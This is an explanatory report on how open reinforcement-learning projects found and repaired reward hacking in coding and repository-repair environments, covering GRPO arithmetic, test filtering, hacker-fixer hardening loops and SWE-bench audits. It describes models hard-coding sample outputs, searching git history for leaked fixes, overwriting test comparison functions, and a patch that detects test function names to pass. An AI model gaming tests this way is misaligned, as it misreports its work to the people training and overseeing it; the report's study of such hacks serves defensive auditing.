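# How open reinforcement learning projects revised their coding and software-agent environments after reward hacking

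## How a coding environment produces a reward, and what counts as a revision

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can score the code by running tests and giving a point if they pass. Between 2024 and 2026, companies and university groups published many recipes for training models this way, and several also described models that earned the point without solving the task.

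An *environment* is a task together with its files, tools and grading code. The *verifier* is the part that decides the reward, usually by running tests. A *rollout*, or *trajectory*, is one complete attempt by the model. *Reward hacking* means earning reward without accomplishing the intended task.

### Two kinds of task

In the simpler kind of environment, the model reads a problem statement like those on competition sites and writes a single program to solve it. The verifier runs the program on a list of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Some projects write the tests as assertions instead. *SimHack* (2026), a study of when reward hacking begins, used medium and hard problems from the exercise site LeetCode, most with dozens of assertions. It gave 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for code that passed. It also planted a loophole, a weaker check that gave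 the same 3 points.

Repository repair gives the model far more freedom to act. In the usual setup, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), a task consists of a real code repository set back to a past state (the *base commit*), a description of a bug, and tests that fail at that state and pass once the bug is fixed. The model works in a shell through software called the harness, which sends it the history so far, runs the commands in its reply, appends the output, and repeats until a reply contains no command. The verifier then runs *hidden tests*, which the model is not meant to see, on the resulting code.

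Builders make such tasks in bulk from merged changes on GitHub. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team splits each merged change into a fix and its tests, restores the repository to its state before the fix, and writes a script that must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. Xiaomi, in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), also runs tests that should pass both before and after the fix, to catch patches that break something else, and requires the same results on eight reruns. These checks show that the tests pass with the developers' own fix (the *reference patch*) and fail without it, but not that they would fail on a bad fix.

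### One training step

In Xiaomi's run a single step takes 1,568 tasks and makes 16 rollouts of each, about 25,000 in all. Each rollout gets a reward, say 1 if the tests pass and 0 if not. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each rollout only with the others on the same task. The result of the comparison is the *advantage*, in its plainest form

advantage = reward − mean reward of the group.

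If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25. Each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the text of the passing rollouts more likely and the text of the failing ones less likely. The basic method applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote in a rollout, so a command that looked up the answer gets the same credit as the reasoning that fixed the bug.

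*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group, however many of the answers were wrong. The model therefore learns from tasks with mixed results. Standard GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With 4 passes in 16 rollouts, this raises the advantage of a passing rollout from 0.75 to about 1.7, and with a single pass in 16, from 0.94 to about 3.9. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant, Dr GRPO, that drops the division because it can make updates unstable on very easy or very hard tasks.

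That single pass on a hard task may be a hack. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that shortcuts overtake genuine attempts earliest on hard repositories because valid solutions are rare. If they are right, the rollouts with the largest advantages are also among the most likely to be hacks.

### How a wrong program earns a positive advantage

In an invented problem, the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list. The verifier has two tests, and the problem statement shows both as examples. The list [1, 2, 3] should give 2, and [4, 9, 7] should give 7. The model generates four rollouts.

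- Program A removes duplicates, sorts the list and takes the second value from the end. It is correct.
- Program B forgets to remove duplicates, so for [5, 5, 2] it would answer 5 instead of 2.
- Program C answers 7 if the list contains a 9, and otherwise answers 2.
- Program D returns the largest value and fails both tests.

The table gives each program's reward, with its advantage in brackets, as the builder adds tests.

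| Program | Two original tests | Plus [5, 5, 2] → 2 | Plus [5, 5, 3] → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.50) | 1 (+0.75) |
| B, ignores duplicates | 1 (+0.25) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.25) |
| C, fixed answers | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.25) |
| D, largest value | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.25) |

With the original tests, training reinforces A, B and C equally. Suppose the builder notices B and adds the first extra test. B now fails, but C still passes because its default answer, 2, happens to be correct. C's advantage doubles because fewer rollouts now pass, so fixing one exploit can strengthen another that the builder missed.

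Programs B and C are both *false positives*, wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. (A *false negative* is a correct solution that the verifier rejects, which trains the model away from good work.) The Qwen team distinguishes passive false positives, which result from gaps in the tests, from reward hacking, in which the model actively exploits something it should not rely on. B is a passive false positive, an ordinary mistake that thin tests missed, while C is a hack built around the tests the model could see. Passive cases are common enough to matter. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 19.4% of the trajectories in one training set had patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix.

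The advantage is the same either way, but the remedies differ. More tests will catch B. In repository repair, though, a model can download the published fix and submit it, and no test will fail that patch because it is correct. The problem is how the model got it. Any such route to the existing fix is called *solution leakage*, and leftover repository history is a common one.

Researchers also define hacking differently. Gui counts a search through git's raw storage for the later fix as a hack, but not a routine listing of the full history or a fix that the model remembers from earlier training. Lu and colleagues define a hack as a rollout that passes the training tests but fails a separate check of correctness, so a correct patch copied from the internet would not be a hack. Hack rates from the two studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

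### What a project can change

A project can revise its task pool, meaning the problems the model trains on and their tests. The Qwen team, for instance, used a model to judge repository tasks and dropped those whose instructions were unclear or whose tests did not match them.

Another part of a coding environment is the execution setting, which covers what the *sandbox* (the isolated container where the model's code runs) contains and can reach. Xiaomi deletes all commits after the base commit from each repository and blocks the container's access to outside sources of the fix.

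The last is the reward rule, which turns test results and other evidence into a number. When Xiaomi's grading model confirms that a rollout depended on a leaked answer, the training code sets that rollout's reward to zero before it computes the group's mean. In the invented example with its two original tests, zeroing program C's reward this way lowers its advantage from +0.25 to −0.50 and raises A's from +0.25 to +0.50. Zeroing C's reward after computing the mean would leave A's advantage at +0.25.

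Lu and colleagues divide the options in much the same way, except that they count repaired tests as changes to the environment, and they argue that repair works better than the alternatives. A penalty depends on a detector, so a hack that the detector misses keeps full reward, and a valid solution that it flags by mistake gets nothing. Dropping flagged tasks shrinks the training set, which in one of their runs fell from 256 tasks to 5. Repair can also fail, since a tightened verifier can start to reject good solutions. Their evidence comes from a small model that they had first trained partly on examples of hacking, in environments where they had planted loopholes, so it is better evidence of how each remedy can fail than of how often it does.

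### Rounds, fixes, audits and versions

A *hardening round* is one cycle of finding an exploit, changing the environment or the reward, and testing again. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated this cycle with language models. A "hacker" model gets up to three attempts per round to earn full reward without solving the task. A "fixer" edits the verifier to block whatever worked. A "solver" then tries the task honestly, and the edit stays only if the solver passes. The hacker attacks the edited verifier in the next round. The loop ends when three attacks in a row fail or after a set number of rounds, ten in their experiments. Three failed attacks show only that this hacker found no more exploits within its budget.

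The second test makes it a round. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), shows why. In one task, which involved a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the hacker disabled a comparison function that the tests imported from another library. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function. The hacker overwrote that one too, and the fixer moved the checks into the body of the tests. Nobody could have collected the second attack before the first fix, because it targeted the function that the fix added.

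Zeng and colleagues also compared a single repair with successive rounds of repair on 102 command-line tasks. They let a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, read the verifier and attack it. With grading in its own sandbox but before any repair rounds, 96.1% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. For comparison, they collected up to 15 successful attacks on the starting version and made one repair based on all of them. After that repair, 83.3% of attacks still worked, or 72.5% if they skipped the checks that protect honest solutions. With the same checks, the single repair therefore stopped fewer attacks than two successive rounds. Most attacks still worked even after fifteen rounds, although the attacker could read the verifier, which a model in training normally can't do.

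Reports often give other figures that are easy to mistake for the number of rounds. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents in 147 environments and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. This *count of fixes* measures the amount of repair work, but it does not show how many fixes followed the failure of an earlier one. One discovery may lead to the same edit in dozens of environments, and many of the 305 fixes addressed crashes or broken grading unrelated to hacking.

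Every one to three days, they also ran what they call an audit round, which searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. An *audit pass* is the part of a hardening round that finds problems. It becomes a full round once somebody changes the environment and checks on fresh attempts whether the change worked.

A *released dataset version* contains whatever changes were ready on the release date. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks for evaluating models, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks between versions 2.0 and 2.1. The problems they list are changes in outside software, time or memory limits that were too tight, and instructions that did not match the tests. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, and it was numbered 4.0 rather than 3.1 because everyone had to rerun their models after the changes. Under the same numbering scheme, closing a reward hack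 in the verifier raises only the middle number. Lu and colleagues' version numbers come much closer to tracking rounds, because each environment has its own counter, which goes up only after a patch has blocked the recorded exploit and still accepted known good solutions.

### Degrees of openness

How much of this an outsider can check depends on what a project releases, and projects called "open" release very different amounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from fully open ones, which also come with data and code. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes grades in between, including a contested official definition of open-source AI that accepts a detailed description of the training data in place of the data itself. A company can also release weights without explaining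 how it works. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* names DeepSeek and Meta as major open developers that disclose little.

An outsider who has only a model's weights can test whether it tries to cheat but cannot see where it learned to. Gui ran several recent coding models in a sandbox where the fix was not accessible, and nearly all of them searched for it anyway. He concludes that they learned to do this in training environments where the fix was accessible. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it without seeing those environments.

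Task data lets others inspect the problems and compare releases. But most exploits in repository repair depend on the container, the history left inside it and the grading script, so others need the environment itself to check a fix. Because other groups had released their environments, Zarov and colleagues could name specific faults in them.

Even a full set of environments shows only their state at release. To learn when hacking started, and whether it stopped after a fix, an outsider needs training logs and preferably the rollouts. A reward curve is not enough, because the Qwen team saw the test pass rate hold steady in a run where honest solutions were declining. Some projects have released much of this information. For the repository-repair agent in Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), the developers released the dataset, the code, and the training and evaluation logs. Agentica and Together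 AI released data, code and training logs for DeepCoder, a model for single-program problems. Xiaomi published a running log of its training.

Projects don't have to include discarded versions in these releases. If a team found an exploit and fixed it before publishing, the release may contain only the repaired environment, and the only record of that round of revision is then whatever the team chose to write about it. Reports are therefore good evidence that the rounds they mention took place, but weak evidence that there were no others.

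## What competition-coding recipes filtered and isolated before training

Groups that train models on competition problems usually publish a blog post, paper or code repository that mainly records their design decisions. DeepCoder, from April 2025, is a well-documented example.

### DeepCoder's problem set

Agentica, an open-source group at Berkeley, and the cloud company Together AI built DeepCoder by training a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model for two and a half weeks on 32 GPUs. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, rose from 53.0% to 60.6%.

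In early experiments, Agentica and Together AI tried several popular problem collections, including APPS, TACO, CodeContests, KodCode and LeetCode. KodCode and LeetCode were too easy for their model. Others were noisy or had flawed or missing tests, and the developers say the resulting empty or misleading rewards destabilised training.

DeepCoder's developers kept about 24,000 problems. The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* gives the breakdown: 16,000 from Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-1 dataset, 7,500 from TACO Verified (a checked version of TACO), and 600 from LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench problems date from before August 2024, according to Agentica's model card, and the evaluation used later ones. Two thirds of the problems came from SYNTHETIC-1, so the quality of DeepCoder's tests depended heavily on other people's work.

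The developers then applied their own filters. A script ran an official solution to each problem and dropped the problem if that solution failed any test. They also required at least five tests per problem, and removed duplicates and any problem that appeared in the evaluation sets. Removing duplicates prevents inflated benchmark scores but does not affect whether a wrong program can earn reward.

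Whether a problem is too easy depends on the model. Jiawei Liu and Lingming Zhang's *Code-R1* (2025) used a weaker 7-billion-parameter model. It kept 2,000 LeetCode problems because their tests were generally reliable, and added the 10,000 of TACO's 26,000 problems that passed checking.

### What an official solution and five tests can catch

Running the official solution catches many faults, such as wrong expected outputs, garbled inputs and impossible time limits. These make a correct program fail, so the builder can drop the problem. But, like the reference-patch check in repository repair, it does not show that the tests would reject a wrong solution. If program A were the official solution to the invented second-largest-value problem from the previous section, the problem would pass the filter, even though its two original tests also accept program B, which ignores duplicates, and program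 C, which prints fixed answers.

The check can also miss tests that are too strict. Some contest problems accept several answers, such as any shortest path through a maze. If the verifier compares each output with the official solution's path, the official solution passes but a program that finds a different shortest path fails.

Requiring at least five tests makes program C harder to write, because it now needs five right answers. The minimum may not catch B, which passes all five tests if none of the lists contain repeated values.

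*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs a set of correct solutions against each generated test. It removes a test if more than 20% of the solutions exceed the time limit, or if more than 40% crash or give the wrong output. The timeout filter can remove at most 25% of a problem's generated tests, and the later filter for crashes and wrong output can remove at most 30% of the rest, so a problem that starts with 40 tests keeps at least 21. Some bad tests stay because of these limits and thresholds. A test that rejects a third of correct solutions for wrong output is under the 40% threshold, and when too many tests exceed a threshold, the pipeline removes only the worst.

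The same recipe requires at least one incorrect solution per problem. A builder needs known wrong programs to check whether a test suite rejects anything, and DeepCoder's published filters include no such step.

### All or nothing, on fifteen tests

DeepCoder's reward is 1 if the program passes every selected test and 0 otherwise. *Open, Compact Code Generator* explains that when a problem has many tests, the verifier uses only the 15 most challenging, chosen by input length. The program has 6 to 12 seconds to pass them.

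The obvious alternative to an all-or-nothing reward is partial credit, a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Bansal (2025) writes in *DeepCoder-14B* that the team avoided it because it could lead to reward hacking. GRPO's arithmetic shows why this is a reasonable worry. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem with 15 tests. Seven pass nothing, and one prints the two answers shown in the problem statement, which happen to be among the tests. Under partial credit, that attempt earns only 2/15, or about 0.13. But standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so the attempt's advantage is about 2.6, the same as a complete solution would have received in its place. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it earns 0 like the other seven, and the model learns nothing from the group.

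Under the all-or-nothing rule, one wrong expected output fails every correct program, so the rule needs accurate tests, which the official-solution check helps to provide. Neither the rule nor the check catches a wrong program that passes all the tests.

Selecting 15 tests gives back some of the coverage that a large suite provides. Take an invented suite of 60 tests and a wrong program that fails only three of them. If the verifier drew 15 tests at random for each rollout, it would miss all three with probability

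(45 × 44 × 43) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.41,

so the wrong program would still fail in about 59% of rollouts. Choosing by length removes the chance element. If one of the three failing tests is among the longest 15, the program always fails, and if none is, it always passes. Long inputs are good at exposing slow algorithms and bugs that appear on ordinary data. Corner cases such as a list with one element are short by nature, and they are the tests that this rule tends to leave out.

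*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) later reused a set of DeepCoder problems and went further in the same direction, adding one large-input test to each. It kept only problems whose human-written solution passed all the tests, including the new one, and needed at least 10 milliseconds of processor time on the large input. This left 3,741 problems for training and 185 for evaluation. The added tests suit the paper's aim of studying rewards for speed, but they don't add any short corner cases.

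### Where the code ran

DeepCoder used two sandboxes. The first was Together Code Interpreter, a commercial service that runs programs remotely. Together AI reports that Agentica ran 1,024 code executions in parallel on it during training. The second was a restricted local Python process that copied LiveCodeBench's grading procedure so that others could reproduce the scores.

A sandbox protects its host machine and can also protect the grading. If the verifier compares a program's output with the expected output outside the sandbox, the program never has access to the answers. This protection is weaker when the tests are assertions that run in the same process as the model's code, because the code may be able to interfere with them. Published descriptions of DeepCoder's sandboxes emphasise speed, isolation from the host and reproducibility, and do not discuss tampering with tests.

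Liu and Zhang are more candid about how they chose a sandbox. They tried remote execution servers, Python in Docker containers and paid services before settling on firejail, a Linux tool that restricts what a process can do. Docker was generally reliable but too slow, running about 20 programs per second on 192 processor cores. Other set-ups produced grading errors when many programs ran at once, because some programs timed out or hit operating-system limits. Liu and Zhang call these errors false positives, but in this report's terms, a correct program that fails because the grader is overloaded is a false negative.

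The recipes recommend testing both the data and the sandbox before training. This matters when reusing a dataset, because the same problem can give different rewards on different infrastructure. Thinking Machines' *Replicating DeepCoder with Tinker*, for example, uses a local Docker-based sandbox by default. A correct but slow program may pass on one system and time out on another.

### AceCoder's model-written tests

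DeepCoder could rely on official solutions because its problems came with them. In *AceCoder*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wanted far more problems than contest sites could supply, so they had models write the tests. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 124,000 Python examples from existing datasets as LeetCode-style questions and proposed about 20 tests for each, including the expected outputs.

Many of the expected outputs were wrong. To filter them out, the team had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one program per question, and deleted every test that the program failed. They then dropped questions with fewer than five tests left. The two steps removed 28% of the questions and reduced the average suite from 18.3 tests to 15.6.

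The procedure looks like DeepCoder's official-solution check, but it keeps the tests that agree with a program written by the stronger model, which may be wrong. If that program doesn't handle duplicates, it fails the one test that covers them, and the filter deletes that test. If both models misunderstand the problem in the same way, a wrong test survives and a correct solution fails it. Requiring at least five tests doesn't prevent this, since all five can share the same mistake.

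The team measured indirectly whether filtering helped. They used test results to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores programs without running them, and had it choose the best of 16 programs. Filtering the tests raised the average score of its choices across several benchmarks from 45.2% to 47.7% when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the programs, and from 56.6% to 57.6% when Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did. The result supports filtering in general, but it doesn't show how many wrong programs the remaining tests accept.

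For reinforcement learning, AceCoder compared its reward model with an all-or-nothing reward from the tests themselves. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 52.3% after training with the test reward and 49.1% after training with the reward model. The paper attributes the worse results to potential reward hacking, which is plausible because a model can learn to write incorrect code that the reward model scores highly. But the paper gives no example of a hack, and for one of the three starting models, the reward model produced slightly better results than the tests.

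### X-Coder's synthetic tasks

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used models to create the tasks, solutions and tests. Because these tasks had no official solutions, the project ran several candidate programs on each test input and took the most common output as the expected one. If six of eight programs print 12 and two print 15, the expected output is 12.

On 500 problems from TACO Verified, where the correct outputs are known, voting among eight programs per problem produced labels that were 94.7% correct. Voting fails when most programs make the same mistake, which is more likely if one model wrote them all. In a separate comparison with four programs per problem, accuracy was 89.9% when one model wrote all four and 92.6% when two models wrote two each.

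The team also picked a best solution for each task. They scored the candidates on half of the tests, giving more weight to larger inputs, and kept the winner only if it also did best on the other half. They put the method's error rate on the TACO problems at 7.85%, which is the share of individual tests that the chosen solutions failed. Of the chosen solutions, 15% failed at least one test.

They also gave the synthetic tasks to GPT-5 and discarded the ones where it passed none of the voted tests, about 37%. This should remove many ambiguous or impossible tasks, along with some that are just very hard.

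Reviewers then checked a random sample of 150 tasks by hand. They judged 90.0% to be well defined, and found that both the chosen solution and the test labels were correct in 87.3%. Of the wrong labels, 94% came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying any printed output. The candidate programs for these tasks printed nothing, so the vote made an empty output the expected answer. A verifier that compares printed output would accept a program that prints nothing. The team added a rule to reject such tasks.

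If the rule works as intended, the share of tasks with wrong labels should fall from 12.7% to below 1%. Wu and colleagues report no second audit to confirm this. Their sample also came from the tasks for supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions. They say they reserve more strongly verified tasks for reinforcement learning, but give no error rate for those.

X-Coder's reward gives partial credit, unlike DeepCoder's. A program that doesn't compile gets −2, and one that compiles gets 5 times the share of tests it passes. The team chose this because it gives the model more to learn from and training converges faster. They add that a wrong label changes a partial score only slightly, but could flip the result under an all-or-nothing rule.

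The difference can be large. If each label had an independent 5.3% chance of being wrong, only 44% of 15-test suites would be free of errors, and an all-or-nothing rule would fail correct programs on the other 56% of problems. The audit found that errors cluster in particular tasks, so the actual share of affected problems would be much smaller. Still, partial credit is easier to defend for voted labels than for tests that an official solution has passed.

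### Expected hacks and observed ones

Most of these rules responded to bad data and unreliable grading that the builders had seen, while reward hacking mostly comes up as something to prevent. The news article *Open-source AI matches coding abilities of proprietary models* explains DeepCoder's five-test minimum as a way to stop models from gaming simple tests. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* says that the reward and the filtered data together prevent tricks such as printing memorised answers. Neither article describes DeepCoder trying such tricks.

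| Project | Problem behind the main rules | Reward hacking | Test after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | Easy problems and flawed tests | Expected | None described |
| Code-R1 | Bad data, grading errors and slow sandboxes | None described | Benchmark scores of the trained models |
| AceCoder | Wrong model-written tests | Suspected after training | Reward models with and without the filter |
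| X-Coder | Wrong labels in a human audit | Seen after training | No second audit |

Code-R1's benchmark scores provide little evidence about the effect of its filters. After training, the model's average over three benchmarks rose from 57.1% to 62.5%, while another model trained on unfiltered data reached 39.9%. Liu and Zhang think their validated data and sandbox probably explain the gap, but the two training runs started from different models.

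Only the X-Coder team counted hacks. They read 700 rollouts of the trained model on LiveCodeBench problems and found hacking patterns in 60 (8.6%). Fifty-six of these programs contained the sample inputs and outputs from the problem statement, and the other four printed a constant or a similarly trivial guess. All but one of the 60 failed the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct general solution.

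This fits a claim in the lecture slides *Post-training Code LMs*, which list it as an advantage of programming that execution feedback is hard to hack. On these problems, hard-coding almost never produced a full pass. It was common among failures, though. By the team's count 566 of the 700 rollouts passed, so hacks made up 59 of the 134 that failed, which suggests that the model resorts to them when it is stuck. (The exact share is uncertain, because 566 passes would be a rate of 81%, and the best X-Coder model scores 63.4% on the same benchmark.)

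Wu and colleagues link the hard-coding to reinforcement learning and say that in the later stages of training the model sometimes exploits edge cases for partial rewards. They give no matching count for the model before reinforcement learning, so the hard-coding may have started earlier. They also don't say how much reward it earned in training, where a program could earn some reward by passing a few tests. They suggest that adversarial testing and better test-writing methods, such as HardTests, might curb the hacking, but they report no new training run with a changed reward or stronger tests.

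## Audits of open test suites and of attempts to repair them

X-Coder's developers suggested HardTests as a source of better tests. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), who made HardTests, also measured how many wrong programs its tests accept in *HARDTESTGEN*, which most training recipes do not do. They had three language models write solutions to 1,253 contest problems. To establish independently which solutions were correct, they submitted programs to the contest site Codeforces, which keeps its tests private, or ran official tests from the site AtCoder.

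### Precision and recall of a test suite

*Precision* is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. If a model writes 100 programs, 40 of them correct, and the tests accept 36 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones, precision is 36/45 (80%) and recall is 36/40 (90%).

precision = 36 / (36 + 9) = 80%

recall = 36 / 40 = 90%

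The 9 wrong programs are false positives, and the 4 rejected correct ones are false negatives. Under an all-or-nothing reward, precision is the share of rewards that go to correct programs.

Precision depends on the model as well as the tests. Here the tests accept 15% of wrong programs (9 of 60). If a weaker model wrote 200 programs and only 20 were correct, the same tests would accept about 18 correct programs and 27 wrong ones, and precision would fall to 40%. On hard problems, where most attempts fail, a fairly good test suite can still reward more wrong programs than correct ones.

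He and colleagues had GPT-4o produce up to three of these four kinds of test input for each problem:

- ten small inputs that the model writes directly, imitating the examples in the problem statement
- twenty random inputs from a program that the model writes to follow the stated ranges
- for problems with only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, ten inputs per answer in place of the random ones
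- "hacking" inputs, for which the model describes flawed solutions, lists cases where they would fail or run too slowly, and writes a generator for each case

A model-written checker removes invalid inputs. Up to eight human-written solutions produce the expected outputs, and the pipeline requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. About a quarter of the problems need more than a plain comparison of outputs, often because they accept several answers. For those, GPT-4o also writes a function that decides whether two outputs are equivalent.

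The table shows the results for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, in percent. TACO and CodeContests are the older collections that several training recipes drew on.

| Tests | Precision | Recall | Precision, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0 | 79.0 | 17.8 |
| CodeContests | 51.6 | 86.0 | 10.8 |
| HardTests, directly written inputs only | 42.4 | 92.3 | 8.0 |
| HardTests, all inputs | 79.2 | 91.7 | 55.9 |

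He and colleagues reported an average gain of about 11 percentage points in both precision and recall. Inputs that the model wrote directly had the lowest precision, which is a bad sign for datasets like AceCoder's that rely on them. Even with the full set, 44% of the accepted programs on the hardest problems were wrong.

HardTests' gain in precision did not extend to human-written programs. On 800 Codeforces problems, its precision was 79.1%, slightly below TACO's 81.5%, although its recall was 12 points higher. He et al.'s explanation is that weaker programmers, including small models, more often write programs that are logically correct but too slow, and HardTests' large inputs catch these.

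### Early audits of SWE-bench

Repository repair has no equivalent of Codeforces to judge a patch, so early audits relied on people to review patches. SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 GitHub issues from 12 Python projects, grades patches with the tests that came with the developers' fix. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) manually compared 251 passing patches from one GPT-4 agent with the developers' fixes. For 82 patches (32.7%), the issue text or its comments already contained the solution. Another 78 (31.1%) were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong part of the code, and passed because the tests were weak.

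The paper reports that the agent's score falls from 12.47% to 5.49% when the 160 suspicious patches are removed. Its headline figure of 3.97% also excludes 35 patches whose logs did not confirm that every test had passed. The team then built a new dataset from more recent issues with no solution in the text, but kept the developers' tests as they were.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests, then ran them on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two authors decided whether the original tests were at fault. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in either of two inputs, but the original test only removed data from both at once. A patch that crashed when only one input was missing data therefore passed.

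UTBoost reports 36 SWE-bench tasks with inadequate tests, including 26 in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that 93 professional developers had already screened. It also reports faults in the parser that reads test results from the log. In one case, the parser had recorded a line of description as a test name. Stronger tests and a corrected parser together exposed 345 wrong patches that the leaderboards had counted as passes. The method needs a passing patch to compare with the reference patch, so it can't examine a task that no agent has solved.

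### Attacking the tests on purpose

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, by Shreshth Rajan, gets around this by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong patches. Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from the Astropy and Django projects. He gave the model the issue, the tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and told it not to return that fix. The model could propose three patches per task. Rajan ran the 127 patches that it rated at least 7 out of 10 for confidence, and 25 passed.

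A passing patch may be correct, so he filtered the 25 passing patches in two stages. A text comparison removed five that matched the reference patch apart from trivial details such as spacing. For the other 20, another model wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and he compared the results with those from the reference patch. Eighteen behaved differently from the reference. One Astropy patch checked the names of the functions currently running and changed its behaviour only when it found either of two test functions.

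After filtering, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. Without the filter, the count would have been 14. Rajan then repeated the attack three times with a stronger model, and three more times without showing it the reference patch.

| Attacker | Saw part of the reference patch | Tasks with a differing patch | Difference on an input from the issue |
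|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch that differs only on inputs not described in the issue may be a valid alternative. The same tests produced rates from 8% to 58%, so a hackability rate means little unless the attacker and the definition of a hack are also given. The filter matters most when the attacker can't see the reference. In that setting, 28 of the 91 passing patches were the real fix, which is often the shortest way to pass the tests.

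Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a public training set, and could score attacks on 16. An attack passed on four. In two of those four, the passing patches may have been legitimate, because the attacker's own description of each one matched the real fix. Rajan could not rerun them because he had saved only excerpts. Between 2 and 4 of the 16 tasks were therefore hackable, but the sample is too small for a reliable rate.

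### How many repairs worked

Rajan next tried to repair the SWE-bench tasks. A scoring formula selected 11 for repair, but the tests for three of these had passed only with the real fix, which left eight hackable tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests meant to block each exploit.

A useful new test has to fail on the exploit and pass on the reference patch, since a test that fails there rejects correct work. Rajan's *gate* ran each new test on the reference patch and discarded any that failed. To decide whether a test would block the exploit, the loop relied on a model judge, which read both and voted. Afterwards, Rajan ran the judged tests on the reference patch and the exploit to see how often the judge had been right.

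The gate removed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) because they failed on the reference patch. When Rajan checked six such tests that the judge had endorsed in a run without the gate, he found an obvious bug in each. One expected a Django function to decode HTML characters when its job is to encode them.

Over four runs, the judge marked a test as blocking its exploit 92 times. Running the tests resolved 61 of these verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. In 14 cases the test rejected the reference patch, and in 16 it accepted both the reference patch and the exploit. The other 31 verdicts could not be resolved, mostly because a test could not be inserted or an exploit patch did not apply.

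| Run | Correct verdicts | Test rejects the reference patch | Test accepts the exploit | Tasks repaired, by the judge | Repaired when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 5 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Gate | 8 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Gate, neutral retry prompt | 9 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Gate, one judge vote instead of three | 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the run without the gate, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of the eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but only one had. This is the cleanest comparison, because a file mix-up meant that the gated runs mostly targeted different exploits from the ones Rajan had verified. The experiment covered only eight tasks and one family of models, so it can't show which version of the loop is best.

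Rajan's SWE-bench checks give a strong reason to distrust projects that rely on a model's judgment to certify their own fixes. If a team adds a test that rejects the reference patch, correct solutions will probably fail too, and the model being trained may learn nothing from the task. If the test accepts the exploit, the exploit still works even though the team has recorded it as fixed. Running the test on both the reference patch and the exploit catches either mistake, and the API calls for all of Rajan's SWE-bench checks cost $14.36.

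The first version of Rajan's paper, from June 2026, reported that 9 of 11 tasks had been repaired, based on judge verdicts. He withdrew that claim in the second version after running the tests. In the third version, from November, he required the test for each wrong patch to fail on that patch and pass on the reference solution. He applied this standard to SWE-smith, a public set of agent trajectories used for training, where he had used model reviewers to confirm 324 wrong patches. He obtained a working test for 290 of them, but no test met both conditions for the other 34.

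### Repairs that pass both checks

A test that accepts one correct patch and rejects one wrong patch can still misjudge others. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) ran model-written tests on larger pools of correct and incorrect patches from many agents. According to Rajan, only 9.21% of the test suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

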